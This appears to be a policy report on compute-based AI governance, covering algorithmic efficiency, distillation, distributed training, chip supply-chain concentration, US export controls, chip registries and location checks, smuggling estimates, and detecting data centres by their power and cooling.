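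Experts did not predict the speed-up either. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15- to 1.3-fold during 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 once the data included Anthropic's newest unreleased models, so a regulator who tracked only public models would have measured a slower rate than Anthropic did.

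METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. Cotra expects the effect to compound, since better models do more of the research that produces the next ones. But each new method takes more work to find than the last, so AI has to contribute more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that this now requires about a tenfold boost to research labour, close to the twelvefold boost that Anthropic staff informally report.

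### Buying capability at inference

A developer can also reach a given capability with less training compute by using more compute at inference. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites research suggesting that ten times more inference compute improves performance about as much as three to ten times more pretraining, though the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases. At that rate, 100 times more inference compute would let a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP perform like one trained with between 9 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP. *Beyond Training* gives a similar example and finds that none of the training thresholds it surveyed impose any requirements on inference.

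Spending more compute on each answer works best where a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time. It is too expensive for most services with many users. Suppose an ordinary answer costs one cent and a much better one takes a hundred times the compute. Someone with a thousand questions about a weapon would pay $1,000 instead of $10, while a service that gives a billion answers a day would pay $1 billion a day instead of $10 million. Using such a model across an economy therefore still takes enormous amounts of compute, but misuse by one determined person may not.

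Ord distinguishes this from inference used during training. A developer can have a model reason at length, train its successor to reach the same answers quickly, and then repeat the process with the successor. This compute counts as part of a model's training if the law counts the generated text. But the developer may keep its strongest systems in-house to train others and release only cheaper ones, so the public and the government would know less about what the best models can do.

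### Copying a stronger model

Distillation can save far more compute than longer thinking, provided that a stronger model already exists. With R1, DeepSeek released six small models trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1. If each example had 5,000 tokens and a 32-billion-parameter student was trained on them twice, the training took 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (8 × 10⁹), or about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is less than a two-thousandth of the compute used to train V3. DeepSeek reported that a student of this size did better than the same model trained directly with reinforcement learning.

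Distillation spreads an ability much more readily than it extends one, because the student model learns to imitate answers that the teacher model can already give. Someone must therefore still use large compute at least once to train a teacher with a new ability. After that, the teacher's owner controls the supply of examples only as long as it controls who can use the model and how much. At $10 per million tokens, the 4 billion tokens in the example would cost $40,000, which looks like an ordinary business customer's bill. Once a developer publishes a teacher's weights, as DeepSeek did with R1, anyone with the hardware can generate examples without leaving a record at the company.

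### Training over many sites

Spreading a training run over many sites weakens the link between large training runs and large buildings, though it does not reduce the compute needed. In ordinary training, the chips share their corrections to the model after every step. For a 200-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, they must move 400 gigabytes each time. This would take 320 seconds over a 10-gigabit-per-second internet connection, while the step itself might take two or three seconds on 20,000 H100s, so the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting.

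Researchers at Google DeepMind showed in 2023, using small models, that sites could train separately for 500 steps and then combine their results. At 2.4 seconds a step, the sites in the example would train for 20 minutes between transfers and lose only about a fifth of their time. Compressing the data would reduce the loss further.

A developer could in this way replace one cluster of 20,000 chips with a hundred sites of 200 chips each. Each site needs enough memory for the whole model and the records used to adjust it, which at about 16 bytes per parameter comes to 3.2 terabytes, or 40 H100s. The developer still needs roughly 20,000 chips in total, and somewhat more FLOP than before. A legal duty based on training compute still applies, but the regulator would find it harder to detect a developer who ignores it, because a room with 200 chips does not show up in satellite images.

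### When cheaper developers catch up

Whether developers with modest budgets will eventually match the leaders depends on how one measures capability, as Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) show mathematically in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. They compare a developer whose training budget never grows with a frontier developer that spends exponentially more each year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware and better algorithms.

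On any measure with an upper limit, such as a test scored from 0 to 100%, the gap between them eventually shrinks to nothing because both approach the limit. On a measure without a limit, the gap usually persists or widens. The exceptions are measures that grow more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, and few useful abilities are likely to grow that slowly.

The same models can show both patterns. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. Suppose two developers start with models that fail 10% of tasks. One has a fixed budget. Hardware improves 1.3-fold a year and methods improve threefold, so this developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year. The other developer, at the frontier, has the same methods but increases its training compute fivefold a year, so its effective compute grows 15-fold a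 year.

| Years | Fixed-budget failures | Frontier failures | Gap in success rate | Tasks per failure, fixed budget | Tasks per failure, frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0 points | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 1.2% | 2.3 points | 29 | 81 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 0.15% | 1.1 points | 81 | 650 |
| 15 | 0.43% | 0.02% | 0.4 points | 230 | 5,200 |

The difference in success rates rises and then almost vanishes, while the frontier model's advantage in tasks per failure grows from nothing to more than twentyfold. A user who checks every task will hardly notice which model did it, but one who wants to leave an agent alone for a month will pay for the better model. No company can multiply its compute fivefold every year for 15 years, but the paper proves that the two measures diverge in the same way under slower, power-law growth.

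Regulators therefore need to decide whether a particular danger has a ceiling. Helping a novice reproduce a known pathogen seems to have one, because a model that already gives reliable instructions cannot become much more useful for that purpose. If so, many developers will gain the ability, and a rule that applies only to the largest training runs will cover it for a limited time. Breaking into well-defended computer systems seems different because the defenders also have AI and the attacker must be ahead of them. That advantage may stay with whoever has the most compute. Fogelson and colleagues leave open which kind of measure suits synthetic biology, software engineering or persuasion.

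The comparison also assumes that both developers get the same algorithmic improvements. Companies increasingly keep these secret, which would slow the developer that spends less. But distillation lets other developers get some of the benefit of a secret method without ever seeing it. According to the cited studies, cheaper models with published weights have often matched the expensive ones in less than a year.

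### The advantage of having the most compute

Defenders of input rules can accept that each capability needs less compute every year and still argue that new capabilities appear first where there is the most compute. The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the leading developers have combined better methods with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues' results also support this argument, because methods that save more compute at larger scale help the largest developers most.

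Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP seems to contradict this. 机器之心 reports that many used far less and that some of the models below that line advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls this very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied there that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods developed since then save about threefold. A new model at that level would still need 10²⁶ FLOP, or almost five months on 20,000 H100s. These are an outsider's estimates, but they are compatible with Anthropic's statement because it covered only most of its models.

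The final training run is also only part of the computing a leading developer needs. DeepSeek's widely quoted $5.6 million for V3 covered chip rental for that run, and DeepSeek stated in its paper that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Someone who knew the finished method could repeat the run for that sum, but discovering the method would have cost much more. If a developer uses 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP on experiments and then 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model, it has used 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to reach the new capability, but a threshold that counts only the model's training compute includes just a quarter of that.

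## Chips and the companies that can make them

A rule that counts chips would avoid this problem, because the chips that ran the experiments are as easy to count as the chips that trained the finished model. It would also cover inference and distillation. But governments would need to know where the chips are, and they can hope to know that only because so few companies make them.

### From lithography machine to data centre

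Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips but owns no factories. It lays out the chips with specialised software, most of which comes from three companies, and sends the designs to TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with ASML's lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light because its short wavelength makes very small features possible.

Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor, so that the processor doesn't have to wait for data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make all of it. A factory joins the processor and the memory into one part in a step called advanced packaging, and TSMC does most of this too. Manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro build the parts into servers, which cloud companies or AI developers install in data centres.

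Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated each step is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities use to judge mergers. It adds up the squares of the market shares and multiplies the total by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²).

A company with a 90% share contributes 10,000 × 0.9², or 8,100. A single rival with the other 10% would add only 100. Ten companies with 10% each would give a total of 1,000, and a monopoly would give 10,000.

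| Step | Who controls it | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | Three companies with 74% | 2,030 |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three companies, the largest with about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 90% | 8,100 |
| Cloud computing | Three companies with 63% | 1,410 |
| Use of AI models | Largest provider has 19% | about 1,150 |

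American authorities call a market highly concentrated when its index exceeds 1,800, and most public debate about monopoly in AI concerns the two steps below that mark. The figure for models is the roughest in the table because it comes from a single service, OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many models. It also depends on what one counts. When Akimitsu grouped the developers of leading models by country, the index for 2026 so far came to about 5,500, because nearly all the developers are American or Chinese.

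A regulator who moves up this chain deals with fewer companies but learns less from each. ASML knows which factory has each of its machines but nothing about the models that later run on the chips. A cloud company knows its customer and roughly how many chips a job uses, but customers can move to another cloud. Upstream controls are therefore better suited to limiting how many chips exist or where they go, and downstream controls to finding out who is training which models.

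The index also does not show which country's law applies. The most concentrated steps are in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, and Akimitsu points out that American competition law cannot reach them. American export law can, because its foreign direct product rule covers chips made abroad with American technology.

The index also would not show whether the controls were becoming less effective against a particular country. Suppose the leading chip designer's share of the world market fell from 90% to 80%, and one Chinese company held the other 20%. The index would be 6,800, still almost four times the authorities' threshold, but China would have a supply of AI chips that required no licence.

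### Minerals and the difference between geology and choice

Further up the supply chain, the dominant suppliers are countries. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips, and the concentration index for gallium production is 9,804. To test whether geology explains this kind of dominance, Akimitsu calculated the same index for reserves, the deposits that miners could profitably extract at current prices.

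| Mineral | HHI of reserves | HHI of mining | HHI of refining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 |

In every case, refining is more concentrated than the deposits. China has 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79% of the world's cobalt. Akimitsu concludes that countries created this concentration, so industrial policy can change it. Gallium is the clearest example because it has no ore of its own and occurs in trace amounts in aluminium ore. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. According to one assessment Akimitsu cites, existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times as much gallium as is currently produced. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when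 cheaper Chinese metal appeared.

Rebuilding capacity would take years, and a new mine can take a decade or more from discovery to first output. China's position may therefore well hold for the life of a law written in 2026, though no physical constraint guarantees it.

China has already used that position, requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banning exports to the United States in 2024. Such a ban does much more damage by cutting off supply than by raising prices. If gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost, a tenfold rise in its price would add less than 1% to that cost, but a manufacturer with no gallium could not make the chip at all. A government that bases its oversight on chips therefore depends on a supply chain that a rival can interrupt.

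### Export licences

Governments already use export licences to control AI chips, while chip registries and location checks are still mostly proposals. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need a licence. It rates them by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000.

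In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed BIS's policy on sales to China of chips below 21,000 TPP from presuming it would refuse them to considering each application. These chips include Nvidia's H200, which is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. The exporter must state the chip's performance, how many of the chips it has shipped to American customers, and which remote users in China, Russia and six other places would have access. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips, and the buyer must screen its customers.

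The rule also caps each product's sales to China at half the number sold for use in the United States, which is a loose limit. If American customers had bought a million H200s, Chinese customers could buy 500,000. Running at 40% of full speed, those chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in less than six days.

Licences are weakest after delivery. The laboratory can confirm that the chips are what the exporter described, but BIS then relies largely on the exporter and the buyer to report where they go and who uses them. A dishonest buyer can resell the chips through another country, or keep them where they are and rent them out.

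On 19 November 2026, BIS acted to restrict chip rental. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as a total of 12 million TPP, in one data centre or across several that operate as one.

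That is about 750 H100s. At 40% of full speed, they would take just over a year to reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about four months to repeat the final training run of DeepSeek-V3. So the limit is low enough to matter for training, but a Chinese company could stay under it by renting 700 chips from each of four unconnected providers. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis of the rule and of chip smuggling by the research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that Chinese companies may also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

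### Chip registries

A registry would give each chip an identity number at the factory and record every later owner and location until someone destroys the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this to nuclear inspectors' accounts of uranium and plutonium, and rates it feasible in the near term. Fewer than two dozen factories made chips with features below 14 nanometres in 2023, so the registrar would need to visit few places to begin the records. Chips already in use when the registry opened would be harder to find.

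An inspector would have to compare the records with the racks, but would not need to look at every chip. Suppose a company registered 10,000 chips at a site and secretly sold 1,000 of them. If the inspector picks 30 chips at random from the records and asks to see them, the chance of finding at least one missing is 96% (1 − 0.9³⁰). If the company sold only 100, the same check would find a missing chip just 26% of the time, and the inspector would need to ask for about 300 chips to reach 95%.

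These odds assume that the owner cannot refill the racks before the visit. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was considering for the annual defence bill in late 2026, lists "periodic" inspections as one way to comply. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections must be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections can be, because otherwise the company has time to move whatever it wants to hide. Rehman is a blogger without legal training, but the point is sound, and the bill's use of the word "periodic" could determine whether the sampling works.

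### Location checks

The toughest option in the bill would have the chip itself report its location. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key in its hardware and returns it, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 4 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server.

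Suppose the server is in Singapore and the buyer has promised to keep the chips just across the border in Malaysia. If a smuggler moved them to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from the server, a signal would take at least 17 milliseconds to get there and back, even over a perfect connection. The smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem nearer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a software version of this check would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, using several dozen servers and the security features already in the H100.

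In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia staff had said in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

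Passing the bill would not guarantee these checks. The Commerce Department could instead choose inspections or written declarations from companies, and the version Rehman examined gives the department up to a year to impose any requirement.

A location check fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and puts it in a device near the server. It also fails if a disconnected chip never responds, unless the regulator treats a missing response as a warning or the chip is designed to stop working without regular contact. More fundamentally, the check locates the chip and not its user, so a company in Shanghai could rent a chip in Malaysia and the chip would pass every time.

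### What the controls had achieved by late 2026

American export controls are the longest and largest trial of governing AI through chips. They aim to hold back a rival rather than oversee AI developers, but an oversight rule based on chips would depend on the same licences and the same knowledge of where chips are.

Export controls have clearly limited how many chips China can make. Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for the controls, said in mid-2025 that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank. Huawei aimed to make 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Both figures come from interested parties, and the second is a target. Even if Huawei meets it, CEPA still sees a material gap between Huawei's chips and Nvidia's for training the most advanced models. Epoch AI estimated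 in November that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre.

Huawei's chips are nevertheless good enough for commercial use. In December, DeepSeek said that the newer Ascend 950 was already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to the news site TechNode. Handling that traffic is inference, which is easier than training to spread over many weakly connected chips. But each Huawei chip used for inference can free an Nvidia chip for training.

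Smuggling may have added more to China's chip supply than Huawei has. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Since 20,000 H100s draw about 25 megawatts, that would be roughly a million H100s. Huawei's target for all of 2026 is 600,000 somewhat weaker chips.

The public evidence for this estimate is trade data. China reports importing 75 times as much from Taiwan in servers, by value, as Taiwan reports shipping to China. Part of the gap has an innocent explanation. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it first sent them, so Taiwan doesn't count a server that goes through Malaysia as an export to China. The category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues argue that many of the servers hold AI chips, because those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia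 cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average.

They estimate the value visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more for 2026. If these are eight-chip servers at $400,000 each, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers with 220,000 chips, which would draw roughly 0.3 gigawatts. The public data for 2026 therefore support about a fifth of the 1.5 gigawatts, and the rest depends on earlier years and on private information that outsiders cannot check.

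Court cases confirm that smuggling happens on a large scale, but not its total volume. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reports in *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026) that the Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with illegally moving American servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China. American officials have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major buyer of Nvidia chips, since 2024. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia came to $12 billion and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

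The controls have had much less effect on the best Chinese models, which in late 2026 were some months behind the strongest public American ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) names a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, as the leader among models with published weights. The American companies' lead is probably somewhat longer than public models suggest, because they have stronger unreleased models.

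A simple calculation shows why a large shortage of compute can produce such a short delay. If one developer has k times as much compute as another, both use the same methods, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor a each year, the smaller developer reaches the larger one's present level after

delay = ln k / ln a years.

With a tenfold disadvantage, the delay is 2.1 years if a is 3, one year if a is 10, and about eight months if a is 27, the top of the range implied by METR's findings at Anthropic. Faster algorithmic progress therefore shortens the lead that a given advantage in chips provides. The formula leaves out distillation and rented or smuggled chips, which would shorten the delay, and secret methods, which would lengthen it.

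Total compute still limits how much a country can do with its models. A developer with a tenth of the chips can run a tenth as many agents at once, or serve a tenth as many customers, and can try fewer ideas for the next model. A Chinese developer can get around a shortage of inference compute by publishing its model's weights, which lets other companies run the model on chips outside China. Chinese models with published weights accounted for about 66% of use on OpenRouter in July 2026, according to Akimitsu.

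How much smuggling a control can tolerate also depends on whether it is meant to limit total compute or the best model anyone can train. A leak of a few per cent does little harm if the aim is to keep China's total well below America's, but it could defeat a control meant to stop anyone from secretly training a dangerous model. One per cent of a million H100s is 10,000 chips, which in one cluster could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in under ten months.

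Having only a few suppliers does make enforcement fast once a government decides to act. Within about two weeks of the November rule, Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro had told customers there that they could not deliver servers already ordered. Nanos and colleagues add that banks had put loans for related projects on hold.

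### How American export policy kept changing

ASML was the only maker of EUV machines throughout 2025 and 2026. American rules about who could buy the chips made with these machines changed direction several times in the same period.

| Date | Decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule requires licences for advanced chips worldwide | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Commerce announces that it will not enforce that rule | Looser |
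| September 2025 | Affiliates Rule extends restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates | Tighter |
| November 2025 | Commerce suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year | Looser |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | H200 sales to approved customers in China become possible | Looser |
| November 2026 | New rule covers remote access and five more countries | Tighter |

The AI Diffusion Rule was the most ambitious of these. It gave close allies easy access to chips, refused them to countries of concern, and set quotas for everyone else. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May 2025. Commerce abandoned it that month, so it never took effect in practice. The November 2026 rule formally repealed it 18 months later. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the Affiliates Rule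 less than six weeks after BIS had published that rule.

The reversals also left companies unsure which older rules still applied. In May 2026, BIS had to issue guidance that a Chinese-owned company outside China still needed a licence for advanced chips, as it had since November 2023, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Some of the surviving rules fitted together oddly. Under the January 2026 policy, BIS could consider a Chinese company's application for H200s on its merits if the chips were for a data centre in Beijing, but would refuse by default if they were for one in Malaysia.

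Politics seems to explain the timing of the November rule better than any change in the technology. The rule came days after Nvidia's links with Megaspeed became a public scandal, and in the same week as President Trump's planned visit to China. The administration was also divided. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the controls earlier in the month, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Commerce's own press release (BIS, 2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

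The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. It exempts American-owned companies there that meet reporting requirements. If Nanos and colleagues are right about the prices, two months of trade data would have justified much the same list at any time in 2026.

*The LLM Mirage*, by Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie (January 2026), argues that compute controls persist because they suit the existing enforcement system. Agencies write export controls as numerical thresholds, enforce them by licensing shipments, and audit them by inspecting physical infrastructure, and chips fit every step. It attributes the controls' instability to Washington's failure to define the weapons use it wanted to prevent. Officials so cited the burden on industry and relations with allies when they dropped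 the AI Diffusion Rule, and the H200 decision became a negotiation over a share of the revenue.

Gupta and Reddie also point to weapons that a limit on advanced chips would not affect. Ukraine's forces use models with a few million weights on small Nvidia computers about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. A dataset of Chinese origin is used to train models to identify the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers, which also takes far less compute than a chatbot.

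Their examples show that chip controls cannot stop military AI in general. They are weaker evidence against controls aimed at the largest general models, which need the restricted chips. Chip controls also have the advantage of suiting existing enforcement, since a customs officer can look up a chip's specification but cannot test what its buyer intends. A better definition of weapons use would probably not have prevented the reversals. Critics could have applied it to the H200 decision, but the officials who can raise a TPP limit could also have declared that the sale met it.

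The ease of changing the rules is a bigger factor. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce change them without advance notice or public comment, so both the opening to China in January and the tightening in November took effect on the day of publication. CEPA argues that such controls work best as "a moving target", because limits written for the chips of 2023 are out of date by 2026. California's compute threshold is harder to update because only the legislature can change it. Congress could require by statute that exporters be able to show where their chips are, and leave the performance limits to officials who can update them each year. The Chip Security Act would create the location requirement, but its inspections and deadlines would need to be stricter.

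## Electricity and data centres

Smuggled chips need power and cooling to be of any use, so governments can also look for them through their electricity use. Every arithmetic step on a chip switches transistors, which takes a little energy, and nearly all of that energy becomes heat. A data centre therefore has to remove almost as much energy in heat as it draws in electricity. One H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, about as much as a small room heater.

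The heat is also becoming more concentrated. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy use, calculates that the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA expects another fourfold rise by 2027, when a rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Denser racks fit into smaller buildings, but they are harder to cool without large equipment outside.

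### Finding a data centre from its heat

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the research group finds and measures AI data centres from public evidence. Its researchers usually start with a news story or company announcement and then search satellite images for cleared land and new buildings. A building is probably a data centre if it has cooling units with large fans, a row of backup diesel generators and its own electrical substation, though a factory might have any one of these. The researchers recognised an Amazon site in Madison County, Mississippi, because it looked like one they already knew in Indiana.

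Permits and utility records also provide evidence of a data centre's power demand. An American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application often gives their number and size. An owner who burns gas on site to avoid the grid needs a permit for the turbines. An owner who uses the grid has to tell the utility how much power the site will need.

To estimate a site's size, the researchers identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units and measure their fans. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products gives the heat that each unit can remove. Then

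IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units / cooling overhead.

IT power is the electricity that the servers and their network use. The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. To get total power, including cooling, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.2 at sites run by the largest cloud companies and usually by 1.4 elsewhere. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI's model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts from seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans. The water flow in a permit document converts to almost exactly the same capacity.

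Where Epoch AI had other evidence, such as a known number of chips, its power estimates fell between 77% and 118% of the reference value. It had tuned its model on those data, so errors at new sites are probably larger. By its own analysis, 80% of estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 100 megawatts probably has between 71 and 140. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much bigger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

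In December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% confidence interval 30% to 79%). Some of the gap is deliberate, because Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent sites. But it also warns that it may miss many data centres below 100 megawatts, and that Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI does not explain in detail how to read the images. A government that wanted to copy the method would therefore need its own image analysts.

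Most of these owners were not trying to hide their data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers governments that would hide theirs, and recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of hoping to find the data centres.

### The power a training run needs

The power needed for a training run depends on its length as well as its size:

power = training compute × watts per chip / (FLOP per second per chip × seconds).

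An H100 at 40% of full speed delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold, therefore takes about 69 million chip-hours, or about 32,000 chips for 90 days. The rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double each chip's 700 watts to 1.4 kilowatts, so the run draws about 45 megawatts. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold, draws about 4.5 megawatts over the same 90 days. A large hospital or a mid-sized factory can use that much, so the load alone would not make a utility suspicious.

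Newer chips need less electricity for the same amount of computation. Nvidia's B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as the H100 and draws about 2.5 kilowatts with the same allowances. Developers can also train with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which roughly doubles a chip's speed, and Epoch AI believes most leading developers now do. The table assumes that each chip reaches 40% of its full speed and that the run lasts 90 days.

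| Chip and number format | Chips for 10²⁶ FLOP | Power for 10²⁶ FLOP | Power for 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 32,000 | 45 MW | 4.5 MW |
| B200, 16-bit | 13,000 | 32 MW | 3.2 MW |
| B200, 8-bit | 6,400 | 16 MW | 1.6 MW |

On current hardware, a run at California's threshold fits easily into a site small enough that Epoch AI may miss it. If the developer can wait a year instead of 90 days, the run needs only about 4 megawatts. A rule based on electricity would work better if it counted megawatt-hours, because stretching out a run does not reduce its total energy, which is about 97,000 megawatt-hours for the H100 run.

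A fixed electricity threshold would go out of date faster than a fixed compute threshold. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every 10 months and the record for computing capacity every 7. Computing capacity per megawatt at the largest sites has therefore grown about 1.4-fold a year. If better methods also cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, the power needed falls about 4.3-fold each year. A model that takes 45 megawatts to train today would take about 10 next year and 2.4 the year after.

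### Electricity use worldwide

National electricity statistics are much too coarse to reveal a single training run. The IEA estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025. That is an average of 55 gigawatts, more than a thousand times the power of the H100 run. According to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026), the world used 28,600 TWh of electricity that year, so data centres used about 1.7% of it.

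Data centres' share of world electricity use is rising. They used 17% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, and those built mainly for AI used 50% more, while world demand grew by 3%. Data centres accounted for about a twelfth of the worldwide increase. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts that demand in the United States will grow by close to 2% in 2026. Data centres are one of the main causes of that growth, along with air conditioning and industry.

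The IEA's central projection had data centres using 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world demand. Consumption at AI-focused sites would triple in five years, growing about 25% a year, half the rate of 2025. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) gives a newer figure for all data centres, from November, of roughly 1,000 TWh under a scenario based on governments' stated policies. The IEA thinks shortages of grid connections, electrical equipment and memory chips make faster growth less likely in the near term, but possible after 2030.

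These totals are a poor guide to how much work AI is doing. The energy needed for a given task has fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA, while reasoning and agent tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much as a simple text answer. A company whose electricity use stayed flat for a year could have answered ten times as many simple questions, or switched to far fewer long agent tasks.

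### Plenty of power and too few chips at Horinger

In the United States, electricity often limits how many chips a company can use. CEPA notes that developers wait years for a grid connection. Some are building gas generators on site instead, although the IEA calculates that a reliable supply requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre's demand.

China has added power capacity much faster than the United States. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* estimated in 2025 that China had added as much capacity since 2011 as the whole American grid has. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) suggests that this build-out could help China narrow the gap in AI.

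Huawei's Horinger campus, in Inner Mongolia, has so far not narrowed China's compute gap very much. Cottier and Bye (2026) studied the campus for Epoch AI in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. They ruled out one group of buildings because it had too few cooling towers for AI servers, which left four buildings with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power. In satellite images, coloured smears on some of the fans showed that they were turning, and vapour above a cooling tower was another sign of activity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) also uses the cars parked outside one building as evidence that the building had opened.

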